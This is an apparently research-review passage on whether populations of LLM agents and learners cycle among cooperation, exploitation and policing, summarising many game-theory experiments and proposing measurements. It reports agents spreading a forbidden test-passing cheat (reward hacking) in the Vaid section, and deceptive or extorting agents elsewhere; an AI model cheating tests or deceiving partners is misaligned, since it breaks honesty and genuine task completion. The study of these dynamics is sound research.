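The two stable states also appear outside Advantage Alignment. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), agents based on the language model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play for them. Each program could read its opponent's code, and the agents rewrote their programs between matches. The agents got their goals from instructions rather than training. Some only maximized their payoff, some maximized it while avoiding deception and exploitation, and some used deception where it helped.

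The researchers measured the average payoff of each type against every other type over ten runs and put the results into the replicator equation. The two games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting colored coins. A player gains 1 for a coin of its own color and loses 2 when the opponent takes one of its coins.

In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximizers took over whatever the starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive population were both stable. Neither result is a cycle, but none of the three types was a dedicated enforcer. The cooperative agents came closest, since their programs mostly contained defenses against the opponent's previous program and rarely tried to exploit it.

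These agents may also be better at telling opponents apart than the three-strategy model allows. In a separate test, Kimi-K2 read the code of 239 human-written strategies and judged whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. It was right 87% of the time when it reasoned step by step.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, treated whole language models as the competing strategies. The six competitors were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played four social dilemmas in every combination of partners, first with no support for cooperation and then under several mechanisms. These included repeated play with the same partners, a mediator who could decide for them according to a plan everyone knew, and contracts that moved payoffs between players depending on what each did.

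The researchers started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1. The table shows average payoffs before and after, on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
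| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, selection removed the most cooperative model, GPT-4o, which still cooperated about half the time in most games. When a mechanism was available, selection instead removed models that failed to cooperate reliably. Rankings could also change during selection. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B fell from second-best to second-worst because it had depended on partners that later disappeared.

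The populations were probably not cycling, since after 1,000 steps they cooperated almost fully in all twelve combinations of these three mechanisms and four games. If they had been cycling through exploitation, at least a few should have been cooperating less at that point. A cycle is still possible, because the measurements could all have fallen within long cooperative phases.

High payoffs do not guarantee that the survivors would resist a new exploiter. In the prisoner's dilemma with contracts, Claude and both versions of Gemini earned the maximum of 2 against the final population. Selection cannot distinguish models that earn the same, even if only one of them would stop cooperating with an exploiter. This may not matter with contracts, because the contract penalizes defection and no player has to give up payoff to police the others, whereas in repeated play only the players can enforce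 cooperation.

### Whether language models punish the right agents

Reciprocators punish by withholding cooperation. Language models will also give up some of their own payoff to punish others, but often not in the way the theory requires.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, agents first chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Each agent then had 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them to a pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Members of the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens for rewards and penalties. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a penalty took 3 from the recipient.

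The researchers compared the results with those of an earlier experiment on people.

| | Average contribution | Agents contributing 5 or less | Penalties per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

All nine model versions rewarded more than they punished, whereas people did the opposite. Llama contributed as much as people did, with hardly any penalties. The o3-mini figures come from a single run, and all the models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models may contribute less, since Tewolde and colleagues found that recent ones nearly always defect when no mechanism supports cooperation, whether or not they reason first.

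When agents prefer rewards to penalties, different conditions for a cycle hold. Agents that penalize exploiters lose nothing by it once the exploiters are gone, but agents that reward cooperators give up the most when everyone cooperates. If seven agents each give one token to each of the others, every agent gives away 6 and receives 6. An agent that keeps its tokens still receives 6, so cooperators who do not reward can outcompete those who do.

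The other difficult condition is that enforcers spread when rare among exploiters, and it fails in this game whatever the enforcer does. Suppose one enforcer contributes all 20 tokens in a group with six exploiters. The pool pays all seven agents about 4.6 each, so the enforcer has 24.6 tokens, including its sanctioning budget, and each exploiter has 44.6. Taking 3 tokens from every exploiter costs the enforcer 6 in total, so punishing them all equally puts it further behind.

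Some models penalize the wrong agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a ten-round public goods game with four players. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every player, and an agent could spend 1 token to take 3 from another. In the human experiments used for comparison, the option to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. It lowered the models' contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens.

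One reason may be that the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors more than low ones. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an agent received 0.62 more units of punishment for each extra token it contributed. Contributors already lose 0.6 of every token they put in, so this punishment adds to the exploiters' advantage. The 32-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more, but only weakly, and contributions still did not rise.

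People who punish contributors are often retaliating for earlier penalties, but Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. In the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the bias against contributors was already strong in the first round, before any agent had a reason to retaliate. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the first-round bias went the other way. Teo calls the targeting results unstable, since they also shifted with the wording of the instructions, and the simulation counted any reply it could not read as no punishment. The results are a reason to check whom an AI enforcer penalizes, but they are weak evidence about how a larger or newer model would behave.

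A related problem appeared in the reputation games of Tewolde and colleagues, where partners changed every round and each player could see its new partner's record. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, much as an enforcer should. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. With reputation, average payoffs rose only 23% to 32% of the way from universal defection to full cooperation, compared with 59% for repeated play with the same partner.

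Clear instructions remove most of these errors. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) assigned roles to eight agents based on Llama-3-70B. The agents ate out in groups of four and split the bill, so an agent that ordered the expensive meal exploited the others. Exploiters ordered it until they were punished, and then they cooperated. Easygoing cooperators never punished, punishers penalized exploiters, and moralists also penalized anyone who failed to punish. After each meal, agents tended to copy the roles of more successful ones. The models nearly always ordered and punished as their roles required.

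The researchers ran six simulations of ten meals each, varying the initial number of exploiters and the size of the penalty relative to what the punisher lost by imposing it.

| Penalty compared with its cost | Two exploiters at the start | Three exploiters at the start |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides | Exploiters take over | Exploiters take over |
| 3 to 1 | Punishers and moralists remain | Moralists take over |
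| 6 to 1 | Moralists take over | Punishers and moralists remain |

When the model set the penalties itself, they were apparently too weak to stop exploitation. With either fixed ratio, the exploiters disappeared. Cooperators did not then displace the enforcers, which would have been the next step in a policing cycle. Moralists penalized anyone who left the policing to others, and only one of the eight agents started as an easygoing cooperator. Once only punishers and moralists were left, both earned the same and their numbers changed by chance. Ten meals would also be too few to show a slow return of exploitation, and nothing in the simulation reintroduced a role that had died out.

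Each of these punishment studies tested only one kind of game, and human experiments suggest that the effect of punishment depends heavily on the details of the game. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay et al., 2025) reports on 7,100 people playing under 360 sets of conditions. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on payoffs ranged from a gain of 43% to a loss of 44%. That effect varied with features such as the length of the game and whether players could communicate, often in combination. If AI agents are as sensitive to such features, a payoff matrix measured in one game could have the wrong signs for another, even with the same agents.

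## What happened when populations were trained or selected

Measured payoffs indicate which strategy should start to spread, but researchers have to run a population to see what happens next. In the experiments below, they trained agents, copied the successful ones or let agents see one another's work. They reported no lasting cycle of cooperators, exploiters and enforcers. Most populations settled or collapsed. A few oscillated, but not among those three strategies, and several runs were too short to reveal a slow cycle.

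### Gradient learners that settle

The closest comparison of imitation with gradient training is a simulation without neural networks. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) gave each of 2,500 players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma two adjustable probabilities. Reciprocity, p, is the probability of cooperating after the partner has cooperated, and forgiveness, q, is the probability of cooperating after the partner has defected. Unconditional cooperation is p = q = 1, unconditional defection is p = q = 0, and tit-for-tat is p = 1 and q = 0. These three strategies cycle when players copy one another with occasional mutation. In this simulation, each player instead moves its own p and q in the direction that most increases its average payoff.

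Suppose cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. If the partner cooperates with probability p after the player cooperates and q after the player defects, one more act of cooperation loses the player c and gains it an expected b(p − q) from the partner's response. The gradient therefore pushes the player toward cooperation when p − q exceeds c/b, and toward defection when it is smaller.

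With c/b at one half, players who all learned at the same speed ended up defecting. When learning rates varied from 0.01 to 0.39, the population reached generous tit-for-tat, which nearly always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Forgiveness fell sharply at first in both populations, but in the one with varied learning rates, the slowest learners still had high reciprocity, so others gained by starting to cooperate with them.

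Gradient learners become more forgiving by degrees, so the cycle does not resume. An imitator can switch from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation in one step, which exploiters can then take advantage of. A gradient learner stops becoming more forgiving when p − q has fallen to c/b, because its partners then earn the same whatever they do. If learners become more forgiving than this, a few players begin to exploit them, the others become less forgiving, and the swings die out.

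This is good evidence that gradient training can end a cycle that imitation would sustain. However, tit-for-tat players in the simulation lose no payoff by keeping track of their partners. If tracking lowered their payoff, they would have a reason to stop, and the simulation does not test whether generous tit-for-tat would survive under that condition.

Neural networks can also settle into cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained networks to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, with each network's own score as its reward. Before each move, a network received the whole history of the game as input. It played half of its games against another learner and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen rules, with no indication of which kind it faced.

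The researchers separated this process into steps to see how cooperation arose. They first trained a network against only the random opponents. It learned to work out an opponent's rule during a game and adapt its play to it.

The researchers then froze that network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned extortion, which means cooperating just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player while keeping the larger share. An adaptive player is vulnerable to extortion because it responds to the incentives its opponent creates.

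In the final experiment, two extortionists trained against each other. Within a game, each pressured the other into cooperating more, and the weight updates reinforced this change until both mostly cooperated. Training on the full mixture of opponents led to the same result in ten repetitions.

Removing the random opponents or telling each network whom it was playing led to mutual defection instead. In both cases, the networks no longer had to work out their opponent's strategy during the game, so they did not develop the adaptability that extortion exploits.

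An extortionist combines two of the three strategies, exploitation and policing, since it takes more than its share and punishes a partner that stops cooperating. The fixed opponents probably also help prevent a cycle, because a network that drifted into unconditional cooperation would lose reward against the many random opponents that do not reciprocate. Training therefore maintains the network's ability to distinguish opponents that reciprocate from those that do not.

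### Shaping, arms races and sanctions

Extortion can also leave one learner permanently exploited. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents based on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, for 200 to 300 epochs. Ordinary learners updated their weights after every 20-round game to increase their own reward. A "shaper" updated only after several games, so its reward also reflected how its play had changed the other learner.

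Two ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma learned to defect, and each earned 1 per round. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and the learner earned 0.10. The learner kept cooperating even though it would have earned ten times as much if both had defected. Under the replicator equation, a strategy that did this badly would become less common relative to defection. The shaper kept the learner from switching to defection by cooperating enough during training to keep the learner's updates pointing toward cooperation, then gradually cooperating less.

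In the same study, two ordinary learners playing matching pennies did oscillate around the even mixture of heads and tails. Their average rewards were −0.03 and 0.03. This fits the theory for zero-sum games, but matching pennies has neither cooperation nor policing.

A second oscillation appeared in *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026), in which four language-model "teachers" wrote coding problems and four "students" tried to solve them. All eight used the same 7-billion-parameter model, each with its own set of small trainable additions to the weights. Students earned reward for correct answers, and teachers for solvable problems that their matched student often failed. Every ten updates, modified copies of the best agents replaced the bottom quarter of each group.

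Over 200 updates, the students' success rate rose and fell repeatedly. Teachers found harder problems, students learned to solve them, and the teachers moved on to others. When a single model set its own problems, it instead settled on ones it could nearly always solve.

This resembles the alternation between factories and inspectors in models with separate populations. But the problems also became more complex throughout training, so the agents may have kept improving while the score went up and down. In a cycle, old problems would become difficult again, and the success rate against current teachers doesn't measure that.

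Agents in two earlier studies could punish each other. Hughes and colleagues (2018) reduced some agents' rewards when others earned more, and these agents learned to fine those who overharvested a shared resource. Köster and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a world with a poisonous berry and rewarded them for punishing anyone who broke a taboo on eating it. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry helped because it gave the agents more practice at enforcement.

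In both experiments, the reward gave agents an incentive to punish. Incentives of this kind let rare enforcers spread, but neither experiment tested whether cooperators would later displace them. More recently, *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulated language-model agents that could punish one another while sharing a lake. It compared how long altruistic, selfish and mixed societies survived. This comparison does not show whether strategies replaced one another.

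### Selection and biased variation

Selection can change a population of language-model agents without changing any weights. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a donor game, in which a player can give up resources so that another receives more. After each of ten generations, the top-performing half survived and passed its strategies on as advice to new agents. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents and showed no reliable trend among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. When agents could spend resources to punish others, only the Claude agents earned more than they had without punishment.

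The trends may not have come from selection. A language model that writes new strategies from old advice could make each one more cooperative than the last, even if cooperation brought no advantage.

Such biased variation can look like one strategy invading another. Suppose that in each generation, rewriting turns 4% of enforcers into cooperators and 1% of cooperators into enforcers. A population that starts with only enforcers will be 40% cooperators after about 14 generations and will level off at 80%, even if both strategies always earn the same payoff.

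In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The researchers replaced agents that ran out of money with new ones that used rewritten versions of profitable agents' prompts. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged for every token they wrote. In a neutral control condition, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with agents that used rewritten versions of randomly chosen prompts. The agents never learned the rules of their market, so they could not adapt deliberately.

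| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the market with fines, but also by 29 points in the neutral condition. The neutral rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, and it may overstate the bias in the market with fines because that market replaced fewer than one agent per round. Even so, without this control, the researchers might have attributed the whole 57-point increase to selection.

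Selection in the market that charged for tokens worked against the apparent bias. That market neither rewarded accuracy nor charged for mistakes, but agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. Policing could suffer in the same way, because reading records and checking claims uses tokens. Charging for tokens could therefore eliminate enforcers even if nobody gained by exploiting others. After 25 rounds, every surviving prompt in eight of the ten runs with the token charge descended from a single founder, so most of the original variety was gone.

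### Selection among programs

Other experiments keep the strategies fixed and change only how common each one is. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) gave four models aggressive, cooperative or neutral instructions for writing programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Populations of 12 agents then went through a Moran process, in which more successful agents are more likely to be copied and each copy replaces another agent. Every condition had 500 runs, and each run ended when only one of the three types was left.

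With equal starting numbers, aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The average payoffs per round, from 1,000-round matches with the most direct prompt, explain why they did badly.

| | Two aggressive agents | Cooperative agent against aggressive | Aggressive agent against cooperative | Two cooperative agents |
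|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 2.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.23 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.99 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 3.00 |

Aggressive agents cannot invade cooperative ones, because they earn much less against cooperative agents than cooperative agents earn from one another. The "cooperative" programs were mostly reciprocators. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative programs, for example, cooperated with aggressive partners only 3% of the time. Cooperative agents can also invade aggressive ones, though for two of the models only barely. The reciprocators that Piche and colleagues trained could not invade aggressive agents on average, perhaps because their games lasted only ten rounds.

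Exploiters therefore could not start a policing cycle in these populations, which also had no mutation to bring back a lost type. Mistakes made aggression more successful. When eight of the 12 agents started as aggressive and 10% of moves were mistakes, aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs, close to the 67% expected by chance.

A larger and longer experiment had a more pessimistic result. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose a language model and told it to be either selfish or collective. The models had already written the programs for both instructions. Over 2,000 generations, users tended to copy the choices of higher earners, and small random changes kept reintroducing the alternatives.

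In groups of 64, selfish users ended up as 81% to 91% of the population across three games, and welfare was 4% to 23% of the way from its minimum to its maximum. In groups of four, their share was 44% to 82%, and welfare was 57% to 91% of the way along the same range. Small groups sometimes consisted entirely of collective users, who did well enough together to attract imitators.

Policing was hardly possible in these games. Each program received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round, so it could punish an exploiter only by withdrawing cooperation from everyone.

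The published shares are averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs, which could hide a cycle. A slow cycle would leave the runs at different stages, so their averages would vary widely. The reported standard errors are at most two percentage points, which implies that the spread between runs was no more than about 25 points. A slow cycle with very wide swings is therefore unlikely, but a fast cycle could have averaged out within each run.

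Selection can also depend on whom agents compare themselves with. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, measured how five language models contributed to a shared fund that protected their savings from a disaster. Within any one group, an agent that contributes less keeps more, whether or not the fund reaches its target. Calculations from the measured payoffs showed that selection favored the smallest contributor in a population of six, which forms a single group. When the risk of disaster was moderate or high, selection in a randomly mixed population of 30 instead favored a model that contributed exactly its fair share.

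Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested whether deceptive agents could invade a population. They gave Gemma 3 12B neutral, deceptive or benevolent instructions, measured payoffs in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma and put those payoffs into the replicator equation. The agents learned and copied nothing between games. The average payoffs were as follows.

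| | against neutral | against deceptive | against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral earns | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive earns | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent earns | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

These payoffs put the three types in a linear order. Benevolent agents can invade both of the other types, and neutral agents can invade deceptive ones. It is uncertain whether benevolent agents would displace neutral ones, because they gain only 0.01 when they invade. If they do take over, everyone is worse off, since benevolent agents earn 1.90 from one another and neutral agents earn 2.33.

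Deception was more successful in a four-player public goods game, where players could not withhold benefits from one deceiver alone. When the agents could exchange messages, a lone deceptive agent earned 7.13 per round, while each of the three benevolent agents earned 1.38. An exploiter earning more than cooperators is the first step of a policing cycle, but this population had no type that could reverse the exploiter's advantage.

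### Imitation that ignores the payoff

Strategies can also spread between agents without any training or selection. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents programming problems with a faulty test. Agents could pass that test only by writing code that cheated, which the instructions forbade. The models' weights stayed fixed, but agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

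Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time in the first experiment. After seeing a teammate's cheat that the record marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Agents then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 still cheated. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

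This is a problem for theories of policing in which penalties work by making exploitation less profitable. Agents that imitated only success would not copy a cheat that had been rejected. These agents may have copied it because it showed them a method, regardless of what happened to the agent that used it.

Warnings reduced cheating more than rejection did, especially before a cheat had been recorded as accepted. After a teammate named the faulty test and repeated the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed no verdict, compared with 82% when it showed the cheat as accepted. In another experiment with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

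Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each agent saw the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. When the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

The outbreak in the networks ended when the task changed. A full policing cycle was impossible because the honest agents that posted warnings could not stop posting them.

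### How a run can hide a cycle

Most of these experiments asked which behavior would spread, so their designs did not need to reveal a cycle.

| Study | Length of run | What could hide a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | 200 to 300 epochs | The training curves average several runs |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | 200 updates | Students face only current teachers |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | 25 rounds | The market with fines replaces fewer than 20 agents per run |
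| Zúñiga Bolívar | Until one type remains | Nothing brings back a lost type |
| Willis and colleagues | 2,000 generations | The results average the last 100 generations |
| Vaid | Five rounds per problem in the networks | The agents that warn others cannot stop |

A short run may show only one takeover. Suppose a policy plays the illustrative policing game against copies of itself, starting with 98% cooperation, 1% exploitation and 1% enforcement, and learns by multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1. Ignoring the time spent in transitions, exploitation becomes common after about 46 updates, enforcement after about 115 and cooperation after about 253. Exploitation would not return until about update 730. If the run ended after 200 updates, enforcement would seem to have won permanently, and if it ended after 500, cooperation would.

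Reward curves can also be misleading. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an agent's average reward against its own copies is always zero, even when its strategy changes. In the illustrative policing game, average reward would fall from 2 to 0 when exploiters displaced cooperators, which would be easy to notice. But it would rise only from 1.5 to 2 when cooperators displaced enforcers, and a developer could easily mistake the loss of policing for an improvement. Averaging many runs at different stages of the cycle would flatten the curve further.

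An agent's reward can rise without the agent improving. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, trained a small language model to negotiate against itself. Its training reward rose while its win rate against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0, fell sharply.

Wang and colleagues traced the problem to matches that nearly always ended the same way, which left agents with almost nothing to learn from. They measured this with match entropy, which is 1 when wins, draws and losses are equally common and 0 when every match has the same result. It is about 0.1 when 98% of matches end one way and 1% end in each of the other two. Low match entropy is a useful warning, but it cannot show whether one strategy has taken over permanently or is dominating for a long phase of a cycle, because nearly everyone plays the same strategy in both cases.

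Cooperation can also be temporary when no agents use a policing strategy. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) describes transient cooperation and oscillations among agents that learn by estimating the value of each action. A steady period late in training is therefore weak evidence that the agents have settled.

### Measurements that would reveal one

The simplest measurement is each strategy's share over time, recorded separately for every run. A developer can save frequent checkpoints and play each one against a scripted cooperator and a scripted exploiter. A checkpoint counts as an exploiter if it takes advantage of the scripted cooperator, as an enforcer if it cooperates with the cooperator and penalizes the exploiter, and as a cooperator if it neither takes advantage of the cooperator nor penalizes the exploiter. If a checkpoint's behavior varies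 between matches, the shares are the fractions of matches in which it follows each pattern.

If each change of leader were equally likely to go in either direction, ten changes in a row would all follow the order of a policing cycle in only about one of every 1,024 runs. If the changes did follow that order, and strategies held the lead for longer and longer each time, that would then point to a heteroclinic cycle rather than a limit cycle.

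Cross-play between checkpoints shows whether old strategies could become successful again. If training improves strategies steadily, later checkpoints can invade all earlier ones, whereas in a cycle some earlier checkpoint can invade a later one.

Head-to-head scores are not enough for this test. In Trust-and-Split, exploiters outscored reciprocators when they met but still could not invade them.

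Developers can also stop agents from learning to test whether learning is driving the changes. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) did this with agents that moved around while sharing a public good, stopping all learning after 200 training episodes and observing what the agents did next. Any pattern that continued after learning stopped came from the agents' existing policies. The researchers also put trained agents with different partners.

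A reinvasion test adds a few agents with an old strategy to the current population, then continues training or selection. To test for a policing cycle, the developer would need to try all three invasions. With the illustrative payoffs and a step size of 0.1, exploiters that start at 2% among cooperators should reach about 13% after 20 updates. Cooperators that start at 2% among enforcers should reach only about 5%, so that test needs more time or more repetitions.

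Each test also needs a control. In a selected population, the developer can add the same number of labeled copies of the residents. These copies have no advantage, so their growth shows how much comes from chance. If a language model rewrites the strategies, a neutral run like that of Pilgrim and colleagues would show how much growth comes from the rewriting.

Wolfe and Plotkin came closest to a reinvasion test. They moved random fractions of a population away from generous tit-for-tat and let learning continue, running 500 trials with populations that had varied learning rates and 500 with populations that had a single rate. Both kinds had been playing the same strategy and earning the same payoffs before the disturbance, but only those with varied rates returned to full reciprocity, and they did so in every trial.
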